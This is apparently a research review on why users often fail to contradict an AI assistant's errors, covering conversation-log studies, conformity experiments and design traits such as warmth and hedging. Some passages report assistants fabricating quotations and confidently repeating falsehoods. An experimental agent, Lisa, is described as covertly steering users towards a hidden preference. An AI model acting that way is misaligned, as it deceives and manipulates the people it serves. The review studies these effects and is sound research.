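Rates for most of the eleven habits differed by three percentage points or less across English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and German. This is weak evidence against large cultural differences in how people treat an assistant. However, three points can be a large relative difference when few people have the habit. Early users of the same product may also be more alike across cultures than the general population is.

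### How users word an objection

In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) closely analysed six WildChat conversations in which users objected to repeated mistakes. One user asked about the asteroid Perdix, received the wrong catalogue number, and replied, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" The question form softens the correction but also allows that the user may be wrong, so it could express either tact or doubt.

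Another user asked for a laptop's driver page and got a dead link. The user quoted the error message and added, "I think that link is wrong". The error left little room for doubt, and Erdal interprets the "I think" as a way of sparing the assistant embarrassment. The user dropped the softening after the second dead link, writing "It is wrong again", and after the third made the complaint that gave the thesis its title.

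Other users were blunt from the start. One asked for a paragraph on a Canadian court case about a woman's right to refuse medical treatment, and the assistant described a teenager whose parents had refused her blood transfusions. The user answered "that is incorrect" and explained what the case was about. The next two versions were also wrong, and eventually the user pasted in 175 words of correct information. A later paragraph was mostly right but brought back a false claim that the woman's parents had opposed her decision. This time the user didn't say the claim was wrong, and told the assistant to rewrite the paragraph without mentioning the family. The user had already corrected the assistant three times, so shyness was presumably not the reason. An instruction was just the quickest way to remove the error, and a count of contradictions would miss it.

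A fourth user quoted a hymn and rejected the assistant's guesses at its title with "thats not the right song" and then "thats wrong", without giving the right title. Al was being considerate when he said "Wait-er?" and let Ken find "Waitress" himself, but here leaving the assistant to correct itself comes across as a challenge to one that ought to know better. It also worked badly, and the assistant kept guessing until the user typed the title in capitals. Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue in *Performance without understanding* that chatbots manage such trouble by using people's feedback, without understanding the problem, and "thats wrong" gave this one very little to use.

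The same person can be tactful and blunt within one conversation. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reprints another exchange, in which a user who wanted internet memes for a casino asked the assistant, "Haven't you inverted the paths by any chance?" When the assistant later got a different meme wrong, the user wrote "That's not how the meme works" and pasted in a definition. Perhaps the user was surer the second time, or had lost patience.

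These examples fit Pütz's claim in *Making Sense through Disagreement* that people question chatbots using subtly changed versions of the methods they use on each other. The examples cannot show how common each wording is, because Erdal found conversations partly by searching for words such as "no" and "wrong" in users' messages and for repeated apologies from the assistant. Both searches would find open objections more easily than hints. The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, and people may address newer assistants differently.

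### Blunt requests and blunt objections

The Stanford researchers classed the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, neutral in 11.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. If users are this blunt, it may seem unlikely that embarrassment ever stops them from objecting.

But the "blunt" label mostly describes how people ask for things. The classifier's instructions defined "blunt" as terse commands or bare requests without softening. The classifier also gave each conversation a single label, so a user who typed twenty commands and one tentative "isn't it...?" could still count as blunt.

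Commands and contradictions threaten different kinds of face, but people who give an assistant blunt orders probably don't worry much about either kind of threat to the assistant. The figure is therefore some evidence that users don't avoid contradicting an assistant to spare its face. It is much weaker evidence about whether they worry about their own face, because a user who types "that's wrong" can turn out to be mistaken and look foolish, which isn't a risk with "make it shorter".

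### What the records leave out

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. That figure does not measure how often users keep quiet about errors, because most of the conversations contained only one user message and so no reply to an answer. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures without a sign was 50%.

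Even in these failures, users were not necessarily withholding objections. In a pattern that Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", the assistant states something false with complete confidence and the user believes it. In the most common pattern, the "walkaway", the conversation simply ends. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. No user was there to respond to the new answers, so the comparison is evidence only about the models.

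Erdal describes a walkaway in which the user had clearly noticed the error. The assistant had quoted a line from the ancient Greek writer Pausanias, and the user looked up the passage and wrote, "i cannot find the line you mentioned". The assistant repeated the invented quotation. The user asked for the full text of the passage, got a longer invented passage and left without comment. If the user had left right after looking up the passage, the record would have looked the same as a satisfied reader's. Biswas and Lin exclude answers that get no reply, so they would not count the final silence.

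The records also leave out people who use other products, or none. The Claude.ai study covers consumer chats and excludes Anthropic's coding agents, whose users may find it easier to object when a program visibly fails. WildChat's users had agreed to let strangers read their conversations, which might make some of them more careful about being wrong. People who found it unpleasant to argue with a chatbot may have stopped using chatbots, in which case all these figures miss them. More records of the same kind would not show how many errors users notice but don't mention. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors or ask people what they noticed.

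## When users go along with a wrong answer, is politeness the reason?

Suppose an assistant tells a user that 14 March 2026 is a Friday, when it is a Saturday, and the user says nothing. The user may not have noticed, or may have thought it was a Saturday but assumed the assistant knew better. A user who was sure of the mistake might have fixed the date by hand because that was quicker, or might have learned that objecting brings only an apology and another wrong date. Or the user might have felt awkward about telling the assistant it was wrong.

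Of these reasons for going along with a wrong answer, only the awkwardness of disagreeing is social. In experiments so far, it seems to be a minor reason when a person is alone with a machine and a more important one when other people are listening.

### What each reason predicts

Users stay silent whichever of the five reasons applies, but researchers can try to tell the reasons apart by changing who sees the user's answer, where the advice comes from and how much the error matters.

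| Why the user says nothing | What should happen if this is the reason |
|---|---|
| Did not notice the error | The user can't name the error when a researcher asks about it afterwards. Privacy makes no difference. |
| Believed the assistant | The user gives the wrong answer in private too. Silence is more common on hard questions and with sources that seem expert. |
| Saved effort | The user knows the right answer and uses it. Objections become more common when they take one click or when the error would be expensive. |
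| Expected no benefit | The user objects at first and gives up after the assistant handles the objection badly. |
| Felt social pressure | The user gives the right answer in private but not where others can see it. Silence is more common with a person than with a machine, and onlookers increase it. |

These tests do not fully separate politeness from other explanations. A private questionnaire removes the onlookers, but it also asks the user directly about the answer, which draws attention to the error and makes objecting easier. A user who speaks up only when the stakes are high may otherwise stay quiet to save effort or to avoid awkwardness, since high stakes can outweigh either.

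Psychologists have faced the same problem with groups of people since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch asked participants to judge the lengths of lines. Each real participant sat in a room with actors who all gave the same wrong answer (FORRT's textbook chapter *Conformity*). *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that participants went along with the group in 37% of trials on average, although the right answer was easy to see.

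In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two influences that could produce this result. Under normative influence, people go along with others to avoid disapproval. Under informational influence, they go along because they take the others' answer as evidence of what is true. If participants write their answers where nobody else can see them, normative influence should weaken but informational influence should remain.

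Observers can easily confuse politeness with real belief in the answer, and sometimes so can the person going along with it. A participant who hears six people give the same strange answer may feel uncomfortable partly because the others might be right. The difference matters to an assistant's designer because making it less awkward to object will not help a user who believes the answer is correct.

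### Workers who followed obviously wrong advice

The strongest case for social pressure comes from *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025). It adapted Asch's experiment for four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small online jobs for pay. The workers classified simple images with the help of AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. Many followed the wrong recommendations, even though they could do the task perfectly without help and so had little reason to think the AI could detect something they couldn't.

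*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023) is an earlier account of the research, covering three studies and 1,085 people. It reports that workers followed wrong recommendations on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. They kept to their own judgement on the rest, but they should hardly ever have gone wrong on these tasks.

Other researchers had explained such behaviour by people's confidence in the AI or their wish to save attention. Liel and Zalmanson propose normative pressure as a further reason. They measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI and used a statistical method called mediation analysis to estimate how much of the workers' overreliance on the AI was due to this discomfort. Discomfort accounted for only part of it.

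This is evidence that discomfort matters, but it doesn't show that workers feared disapproval. A worker who sees a dog and reads the AI's answer, "cat", might suspect a trick question or a misread instruction. That worker would feel uneasy about disagreeing and might follow the AI out of doubt. To show that discomfort causes conformity, researchers would have to reduce the discomfort without making the AI seem less reliable, for example by letting some workers keep their answers hidden from both the AI and the employer.

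Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. Normative pressure could explain this, since people will put up with more awkwardness to prevent a serious mistake. A wish to save effort could explain it equally well, because crowd-workers often earn more by working faster and might look carefully only when the result seems to matter. The finding also appears to conflict with the Claude.ai conversations, in which users criticised answers less on the highest-stakes tasks. The results probably differ because anyone could check these images at a glance, while few people can check a regulatory filing.

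The comparison with human advice is the hardest result to reconcile with politeness. Liel and Zalmanson found that workers were more likely to follow recommendations from an algorithm than identical ones from people. If workers had been trying to spare the adviser's feelings, they should have deferred more to people. In a preliminary paper, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), Liel and Zalmanson had already found that misleading advice was persuasive when presented as an AI's, even compared with advice presented as a crowd's.

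Liel and Zalmanson trace the pressure to agree with an AI to the legitimacy that algorithms have in workplaces and in society. They do not claim that workers are trying to spare the AI embarrassment. An employer who supplies an AI recommendation seems to vouch for it, so disagreeing with the recommendation can feel like disagreeing with the employer. On many crowdwork sites, the employer can also refuse to pay for work that looks wrong. This would count as social pressure, since workers expect disapproval from the employer, though not from the AI.

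These tasks also differ from a conversation with an assistant. The workers had to choose an answer, and they could reject the AI's without telling it anything. A user who quietly changes Friday to Saturday has neither accepted the AI's answer nor told it that it was wrong, and experiments of this type can't record that.

### Several agents at once

If one assistant exerts little pressure, several that agree with each other might exert more. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, whether one agent gave them all or several shared them, so any effect of adding agents could not come from extra arguments.

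After each discussion, participants rated statements about both kinds of influence on a seven-point scale. One statement about normative influence was that they had felt they had to agree with the agents. The average rating rose from 3.1 with one agent to 3.8 with five on one topic, and from 2.9 to 3.7 on the other. Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. Participants seem to have treated agreement among the agents as repetition, perhaps because they assumed one system ran them all.

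In response to an open question, 3% of people who met one agent said they had felt pressure to agree, compared with 12% of those who met three and 20% of those who met five. These percentages represent only one, four and six people. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the one-agent group, and younger people within the five-agent group felt more pressure. The age gap could account for about a third of the difference in ratings on the one topic for which Song and colleagues give the figure.

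Some of the pressure may have come from the host, another AI agent that ran the discussion. One participant felt like an outsider when the host announced that Bella, Cody and Nathan all agreed. Another compared the agents to a high-school clique, "mean girls but with AI". A human host who announced the same agreement might have made people feel just as excluded, whatever they thought of the agents.

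More pressure didn't always produce more agreement. When the agents opposed them, people who met three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who met one moved slightly away. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt so pushy that some people resisted. If they are right, feeling pressured can make users either more or less willing to object.

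#### One dissenting AI

In experiments like Asch's, a single ally makes it easier to resist a group. Tsuchiya and Baba tested a similar idea with AIs, using 348 people from a Japanese crowdwork site. Participants read a profile and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

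With five AIs, participants whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to it at these rates:

| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Second date | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced switching for reoffending and dating, though not for income. Tsuchiya and Baba describe this as a reduction in conformity pressure, but people who felt no pressure at all should also have switched less. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are:

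(0.7 / 0.3)^(number in the majority − number in the minority)

When all five agree, this gives odds of about 69 to 1, or a 99% chance that they are right. With one dissenter the odds are about 13 to 1, or 93%, and with two they are 7 to 3, or 70%. The AIs were trained on the same data, so their errors were probably not independent and the true chances were likely less extreme. But a dissenter is still evidence against the majority, so a sensible person would trust the majority less.

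Participants also reported little pressure. After the tasks, they were asked whether they had felt pressure from the AI or found it pushy. Their average answers ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no significant difference between one, three and five AIs. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a chatty tone did not raise the average significantly either. Participants answered only once, about the whole session, so their answers don't show whether a dissenter made them feel freer.

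Some participants showed signs of normative influence. In one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, people who felt more pressure also switched more often, but with nine comparisons, one such correlation could easily be chance. A few participants wrote that repeated opinions felt pressing or that they had to go along with the majority, while others wrote that they had simply counted votes.

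It is unclear why extra agents created more pressure in the discussions of social issues but not in the prediction tasks. In the discussions, participants talked about their opinions and the host could single them out, while in the prediction tasks they read advice about questions with right answers. A user checking a date or a calculation with an assistant is in a situation more like the prediction tasks.

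#### Reasons persuade more than a bare answer

Moral questions are a harder test, because people might be expected to resist a machine's opinion about right and wrong. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants answered in a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answers. Others heard those answers in recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. For some of the participants who heard the recordings, the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

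On an index where a lower score means more conformity, participants accompanied by six people averaged 1.12, those whose AI gave reasons averaged 1.23, and those whose AI gave only answers averaged 1.56. A single AI that gave reasons therefore had nearly as much influence as six people. If participants had gone along to avoid offending the AI, an answer without reasons should have swayed them about as much. Venerina and colleagues also suspect that different mechanisms lead people to follow an AI and to follow a group.

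This fits the earlier research on robots that Tsuchiya and Baba review. In simple visual tasks, people conform less to robots and on-screen characters than to other people, but robots have more informational influence on uncertain tasks, such as judging someone's emotions. Normative influence from robots tends to be weaker, although it can grow when they look or behave more like people.

### When a colleague is listening

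The clearest descriptions of people holding back with an AI come from *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held video calls with Lisa, a talking AI agent with a cartoon face. The pairs played consultants advising a school on pizzas for a celebration, a course on global citizenship and a plan for a classroom building on Mars. Lisa had a hidden preference on each question and nudged the pair towards it.

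Each pair tried three arrangements, one per task. In one, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak during pauses. In another, she waited at the edge until someone invited her in. In the third, she stayed in private side rooms where each person could consult her alone.

Participants readily disagreed with Lisa. They questioned her claims, discussed her biases and joined forces against her. One explained that Lisa was not on an equal footing with the people, so "I don't have to placate her". This participant, at least, saw no need to help the machine save face, and found it easier to criticise than a colleague would have been.

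But participants also admitted to holding back more than they would have liked. One said that interrupting Lisa felt wrong because they were used to hearing people out in a group. Another said that they objected more politely than they would have in private because their partner was watching, and people are "afraid of the judgment of other humans". A third thought that the AI didn't care how they treated it, but that human social rules still affected their behaviour.

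Human onlookers can therefore make it socially harder to object even when the machine does not. A user in a meeting may not worry about hurting Lisa, but still has to think about how an objection looks to a colleague. The same could happen when a teacher projects a chat for a class.

The partner's wishes also mattered. When one person sent Lisa back to the edge, the other might ask, "Why'd you kick her out?" Some participants gave in to avoid friction with their partner over the AI, saying that they didn't want Lisa there but that their partner could invite her. Other pairs left Lisa at the table, even when she was visibly frustrating them, because "sending her out didn't really feel worth it", which sounds more like avoiding effort than avoiding embarrassment.

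Participants rarely disagreed with Lisa even in the private rooms, where they had no audience. If they didn't like what she said, they left. They also accepted suggestions that seemed to support their own ideas, and so failed to notice when she was steering them. For example, one participant had planned a Japanese tea ceremony for the course and came back from the private room talking about trade routes. Participants with strong assigned opinions also said they watched less for errors in the private rooms than when Lisa was waiting at the edge of the shared call.

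An audience can make users' objections both more polite and more frequent. Users may want to impress a partner, but the partner may also spot an error and back up a complaint. An audience might even think better of a user who disagrees, because accepting everything an AI says can look lazy.

Johnson and colleagues interviewed people to learn why they held back, but did not count the criticisms they kept to themselves. The three arrangements in the study differed in several ways at once, including how visible Lisa was and how much control people had over her. Half the participants had never used a voice-based AI of this kind. People may care less about how they treat an AI in front of others once talking to one in a meeting is ordinary.

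### People worry less about a machine's judgement

Research on medical interviews has found a related effect of being watched. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people answer health screening questions from a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that she was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room was controlling her and could see and hear the participant. In both groups, the interviewer was actually automated for some participants and operated by a person for others.

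Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people and analysed 154, excluding, among others, those who didn't believe what they were told about who was in control. Participants who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and less effort to make a good impression than those who thought a person was in control. Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either.

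The earlier research they review supports the same conclusion. People disclose more in computerised questionnaires than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour. They also answer more honestly in face-to-face interviews if they can write an answer down and seal it in an envelope, so that the interviewer doesn't learn it at the time.

This counts against the idea that people fear a machine's disapproval as they fear a person's. The evidence is indirect, though, because admitting to heavy drinking risks embarrassing only the speaker, while telling someone they are wrong can also embarrass the listener. The findings are most relevant to users who keep quiet in case their objection is mistaken. These users should have less to fear if they believe nobody is monitoring the assistant.

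But when a company or employer keeps the logs, users might still be cautious with an assistant as unthreatening as the automated interviewer, because they imagine a person reading the transcript later.

### How much of the silence each reason can explain

When users don't contradict a wrong answer about something they don't know, it is probably often because they haven't noticed the error. The experiments here don't measure how often, because the crowd-workers' images were easy enough that they could see the right answer, and the prediction tasks asked for judgements that nobody could verify in advance. In conversation records, users often seem to believe confident false statements, but a researcher can't tell from the record alone whether they had doubts.

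When users doubt a wrong answer but go along with it, the best-supported explanation is that they believe the assistant. People switched to an AI majority's answer more often when the majority was unanimous, and so more likely to be right. They gave more weight to an AI that explained itself. Crowd-workers preferred a machine's advice to the same advice from people. Informational influence, or believing the assistant, predicts each of these results better than politeness does.

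The evidence that users go along with wrong answers to save effort is mostly indirect. This explanation fits the crowd-workers who took more care when their decisions seemed important, the pairs who couldn't be bothered to dismiss Lisa, and the user who removed a false claim by asking for a rewrite without it. It is also a natural explanation for users who are certain of the mistake, since they no longer need the assistant to correct it.

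There is even less evidence that users expect no benefit from objecting, mainly cases such as the user who left after receiving a second invented passage of Pausanias. Another example comes from the video calls, where pairs who had agreed with each other often ignored Lisa's objections. One participant summed up the attitude as "well, who cares?" The pairs saw no point in convincing an AI when the decision was theirs.

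In these experiments, social pressure explains little of why people alone with one assistant didn't contradict it. Only one of the 31 people who discussed social issues with a single agent reported pressure to agree, though with so few people, the true share could be as high as about one in six. The crowd-workers followed wrong advice on at most 26.5% of tasks, and discomfort accounted for only part of that. There is even less evidence that people go along out of politeness to the machine itself, since the best-known experiment showing such politeness did not replicate and people deferred to an algorithm more than to a human adviser.

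Social pressure probably explains more of users' agreement with wrong answers when other people can see the exchange. The pairs with Lisa said so, and there is much stronger evidence that people fear human judgement than that they fear a computer's. But some of those pairs challenged her more together than alone, so an audience could increase or decrease the number of errors that go unmentioned.

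## Which traits of an assistant make it harder or easier to contradict?

Designers can choose whether an assistant gushes, defers, admits doubt, goes by a human name or seems hurt. Each of these traits might change how awkward it feels to contradict the assistant. It might also change how much users believe the assistant, or how carefully they read its answers.

Most of the experiments measure agreement, meaning how often people give the assistant's answer as their own. People who agree with fewer wrong answers have more chances to correct the assistant, but lower agreement doesn't show that they do.

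### Warmth

It is harder to send back soup when the waiter has been charming, and a friendly chatbot might likewise be harder to contradict. Brown and Levinson's formula suggests instead that friendliness should make objecting easier, as it is between friends, because it reduces the distance between speaker and hearer.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six tricky multiple-choice questions, along with answers from either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. Three of the six answers were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths; the wrong answer was a mosquito and the right one a tigress from the Himalayan foothills. The warm answers had the same content as the neutral ones, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants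 could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about 2.1 times as high if it was warm rather than neutral. Someone with an even chance of accepting a mistake from the neutral chatbot would accept it from the warm one about two times in three. When the chatbot was right, the ratio was about 1.9, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers, but the two ratios are close enough that warmth may simply have made people more agreeable in general. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answer or got the question right. Each question had two other wrong options, so a person could reject the chatbot's mistake and still choose a wrong answer.

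Embarrassment is not an obvious explanation. Participants answered on a form, so they could disagree with the chatbot without telling it, and almost 60% never sent it a message. Only seven people mentioned its warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them saw it as a negative. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot, without their noticing, when other sources conflict with it. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse.

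The analysis controlled for how much people trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but people reported both after seeing its answers. If the warm tone changed these opinions, the estimate leaves out part of its effect. The neutral chatbot also seemed fairly warm to participants, who rated it 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.7 for the warmer one.

### Politeness

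In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people were less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers when it was polite. They gave 120 students at Clemson University and the US military academy at West Point a hard 30-question quiz and a simulated chatbot to help with it. Nine of the chatbot's answers were false. One credited Hearst Castle, which Julia Morgan designed, to an invented Italian immigrant named Giancarlo Fabbroni. Some students read answers in a neutral, encyclopedia-like style, while others read versions reworded to include two politeness markers, such as "with respect".

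Students chose the chatbot's false answer on 25% of trials with the neutral version and 20% with the polite one. These percentages fit the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions, not just the nine with false answers. On that reading, students followed about 83% of the neutral chatbot's false answers and 67% of the polite one's. Politeness barely reduced how often they followed right answers, which was 91% of the time with the neutral version and 89% with the polite one.

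Pak and colleagues began with the idea that a neutral tone can threaten the reader's face. An answer that doesn't try to spare a reader's pride may seem condescending, and readers who feel ignorant may rely on the chatbot. The students' ratings don't support this account, since the two groups rated their own knowledge and their trust in the chatbot about equally. Students who got the polite version reported more mental effort, and Pak and colleagues think they read more attentively. That could be because "with respect" is unusual in an encyclopedia entry, in which case the benefit might disappear as readers got used to it.

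The rewording also changed more than the tone. The polite version of the Fabbroni story ends by remarking that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which gives the reader a reason to doubt it. The polite version of the true answer contains no similar phrase. If the rewording added such phrases to other false answers, the students may have been reacting to a hint of uncertainty.

The two experiments tested different kinds of niceness, so their results are compatible. Compliments and exclamation marks are what Brown and Levinson call positive politeness, while "with respect" is closer to negative politeness, which keeps a respectful distance. A friendly chatbot might lower a reader's guard in a way that a deferential one might not. The tasks also differed. The students learned after each question whether they had got it right, so they soon knew that the chatbot made mistakes. To find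 out whether friendliness and deference have opposite effects, researchers would have to test both on the same questions and let people reply.

Politeness also matters when the assistant corrects the user. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine making a choice, such as ordering a burger and fries, and showed them a chatbot's attempt to change their minds. "You should not eat a burger" made people angrier and feel more that their freedom was threatened than a gentle suggestion did, though they found the gentle suggestion dull. Users often object because an assistant has disagreed with them, so softer wording might helpfully prevent some mistaken objections, but it might also prevent correct ones, which would do harm. Participants in this experiment could not argue back, because they chose their lines from buttons.

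### Admitting doubt

An assistant that begins with "I'm not sure" has claimed less, so contradicting it seems less rude. Users also risk less embarrassment, because questioning a tentative answer looks less foolish if the answer turns out to be right. But hedging gives people a reason to believe the answer less, which would reduce agreement even if they felt no awkwardness.

Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after the neutral-sounding "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's".

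Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on longer answers. They asked 404 people in the United States to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong, and could check anything online. For one group, half the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with impersonal phrases like "It's unclear, but". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

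People in the "I'm not sure" group accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The most likely explanation is that hedges led people to check answers, which helped them catch the wrong ones without giving them reason to reject the right ones. They reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. When the assistant was right, people in this group got the question right slightly less often if the answer was hedged (89%) than if it wasn't (93%). They were also less willing to use the system in future, averaging 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for people who saw no hedges.

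The harm can be much greater when people have no way to check. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI, out of the person's sight, picks and places one. In the study, 210 people watched recordings of these sessions, in which the AI had picked the wrong piece nearly two-thirds of the time. For each move, they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. This is closer to objecting than choosing a quiz answer is, although their choices had no effect on the recordings.

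One group saw messages that precisely described the piece the AI had picked. Two other groups saw the same descriptions with hedges added to some. In one of these groups, the researchers, who knew the right pieces, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged whenever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty.

| Experiment | Hedge | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed when the AI was right |
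|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but…" on a random half | 67% without hedges, 52% with | 89% without, 90% with |
| Kim and colleagues | "It's unclear, but…" on a random half | 67% without, 60% with | 89% without, 89% with |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Only on wrong moves | 57% without, 36% with | 79% without, 74% with |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Where the AI was uncertain | 57% without, 50% with | 79% without, 60% with |

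Of the hedges in the table, only those based on the AI's own uncertainty lowered agreement more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but with about 42 people in each group, neither drop was statistically significant. When the AI hedged a right move this way, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because an unhedged message looks more trustworthy beside hedged ones.

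Real assistants are not very good at deciding when to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers it collected from language models. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is worth taking seriously, but a user who objects only to hedged answers will miss most of the errors.

Showing uncertainty as a number also doesn't have the same effect as stating it in a sentence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions and showed some of them how uncertain the model was. An uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. Highlighting individual uncertain words raised agreement from 67% to 73%. Neither display improved accuracy. Uncertainty scores tend to be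 too low when a language model is wrong, so they can reassure people about wrong answers.

An assistant can also express too much doubt. In a study by Xu and colleagues based on the word game Codenames, moderate uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either high or low uncertainty. Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, suggests first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

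The reasons people gave for their choices suggest that hedges work mainly by changing what people believe. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, more than half of those who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. They searched elsewhere, much as they might after a poor search result. A hedge can therefore help a user avoid an error without the user telling the assistant about it.

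### Giving details

In the puzzle experiment, people rejected more of the AI's wrong moves when it precisely described the piece it had chosen, even though it didn't hedge and sounded no less confident. The AI's original messages were often vague and sometimes just repeated the person's instruction. People who saw only these messages accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell them apart. Precise descriptions lowered acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right ones at 79%. If someone asks for the pink spiral and reads that the AI has placed a pink star, the mistake is obvious, and they have something definite to object to.

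*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an assistant's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, so an assistant that edits out every inconsistency may remove the clue a user needed to notice a mistake. Polished documents seem to discourage questions in much the same way.

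Detail can also make users feel that an answer has already been checked. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed the model's reasoning as a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step, people searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% when they saw no scores. One participant explained that the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

### Names, faces, voices and "I"

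An assistant with a name and a portrait may seem to have face in Goffman's sense. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) sorts humanlike features by how people process them. A name or picture quickly shapes how a chatbot feels to its user, while a chatty style works through slower, more deliberate reading. On this view, a portrait could make users more careful before they read anything, whereas a label like "bot#156" would not.

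The evidence so far suggests that giving an assistant a face affects how polite users are more than whether they agree with it. In an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, a human face kept users polite for longer. When Tsuchiya and Baba had people face panels of AIs, giving the AIs faces and names did not significantly increase the pressure people reported. A user can be polite and still object, as in "Sorry, I think that's the wrong date." Yazan and colleagues mention research in which people were more forgiving of errors by a more human-like chatbot, but people can forgive an error and still correct it.

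Speech affects how easy it is to object in practice, as well as socially. A listener has to interrupt the assistant or remember the mistake until it finishes, while a reader can stop at the mistake and type. At least one person on the video calls with Lisa felt that interrupting was wrong. Neither that study nor the one in which students spoke and typed to ChatGPT included planted errors to test whether people correct speech or text more often.

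The word "I" is the easiest of these features to isolate, because the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues compared "I'm not sure" with "It's unclear". The word "I" did not make the system seem more human, which might have made it harder to contradict, and the group that read "I" accepted fewer wrong answers. The difference in overall agreement between the two hedged groups was not statistically significant. About 21% of people who read "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, against 7% of those who read "It's unclear", who more often blamed the question or the available information. "I" may help by making clear whose answer is in doubt. If so, "I'm certain" might make a wrong answer harder to challenge than an impersonal statement would.

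### Apparent feelings

An assistant that seems hurt could make users worry about upsetting it, as the nurse might worry about upsetting the doctor. A chatbot that answered a correction with "I tried so hard on this" would put its user in the position of the street salesman's customers, even if nobody designed it to do that.

None of the experiments described here directly tests whether an assistant that seems to have feelings is harder to contradict. The title of the study with Lisa, *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, suggests that an AI can make people feel guilty, but not that guilt stops them from objecting. An assistant that sulked might even attract more complaints, since assertive students were more hostile to a bossy partner when they thought it was human. To test the question directly, researchers could plant two errors in a task. After a user corrected the first, the assistant would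 either just fix it or also say that it felt embarrassed. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group reported the second error, and privately ask the rest whether they had noticed it.

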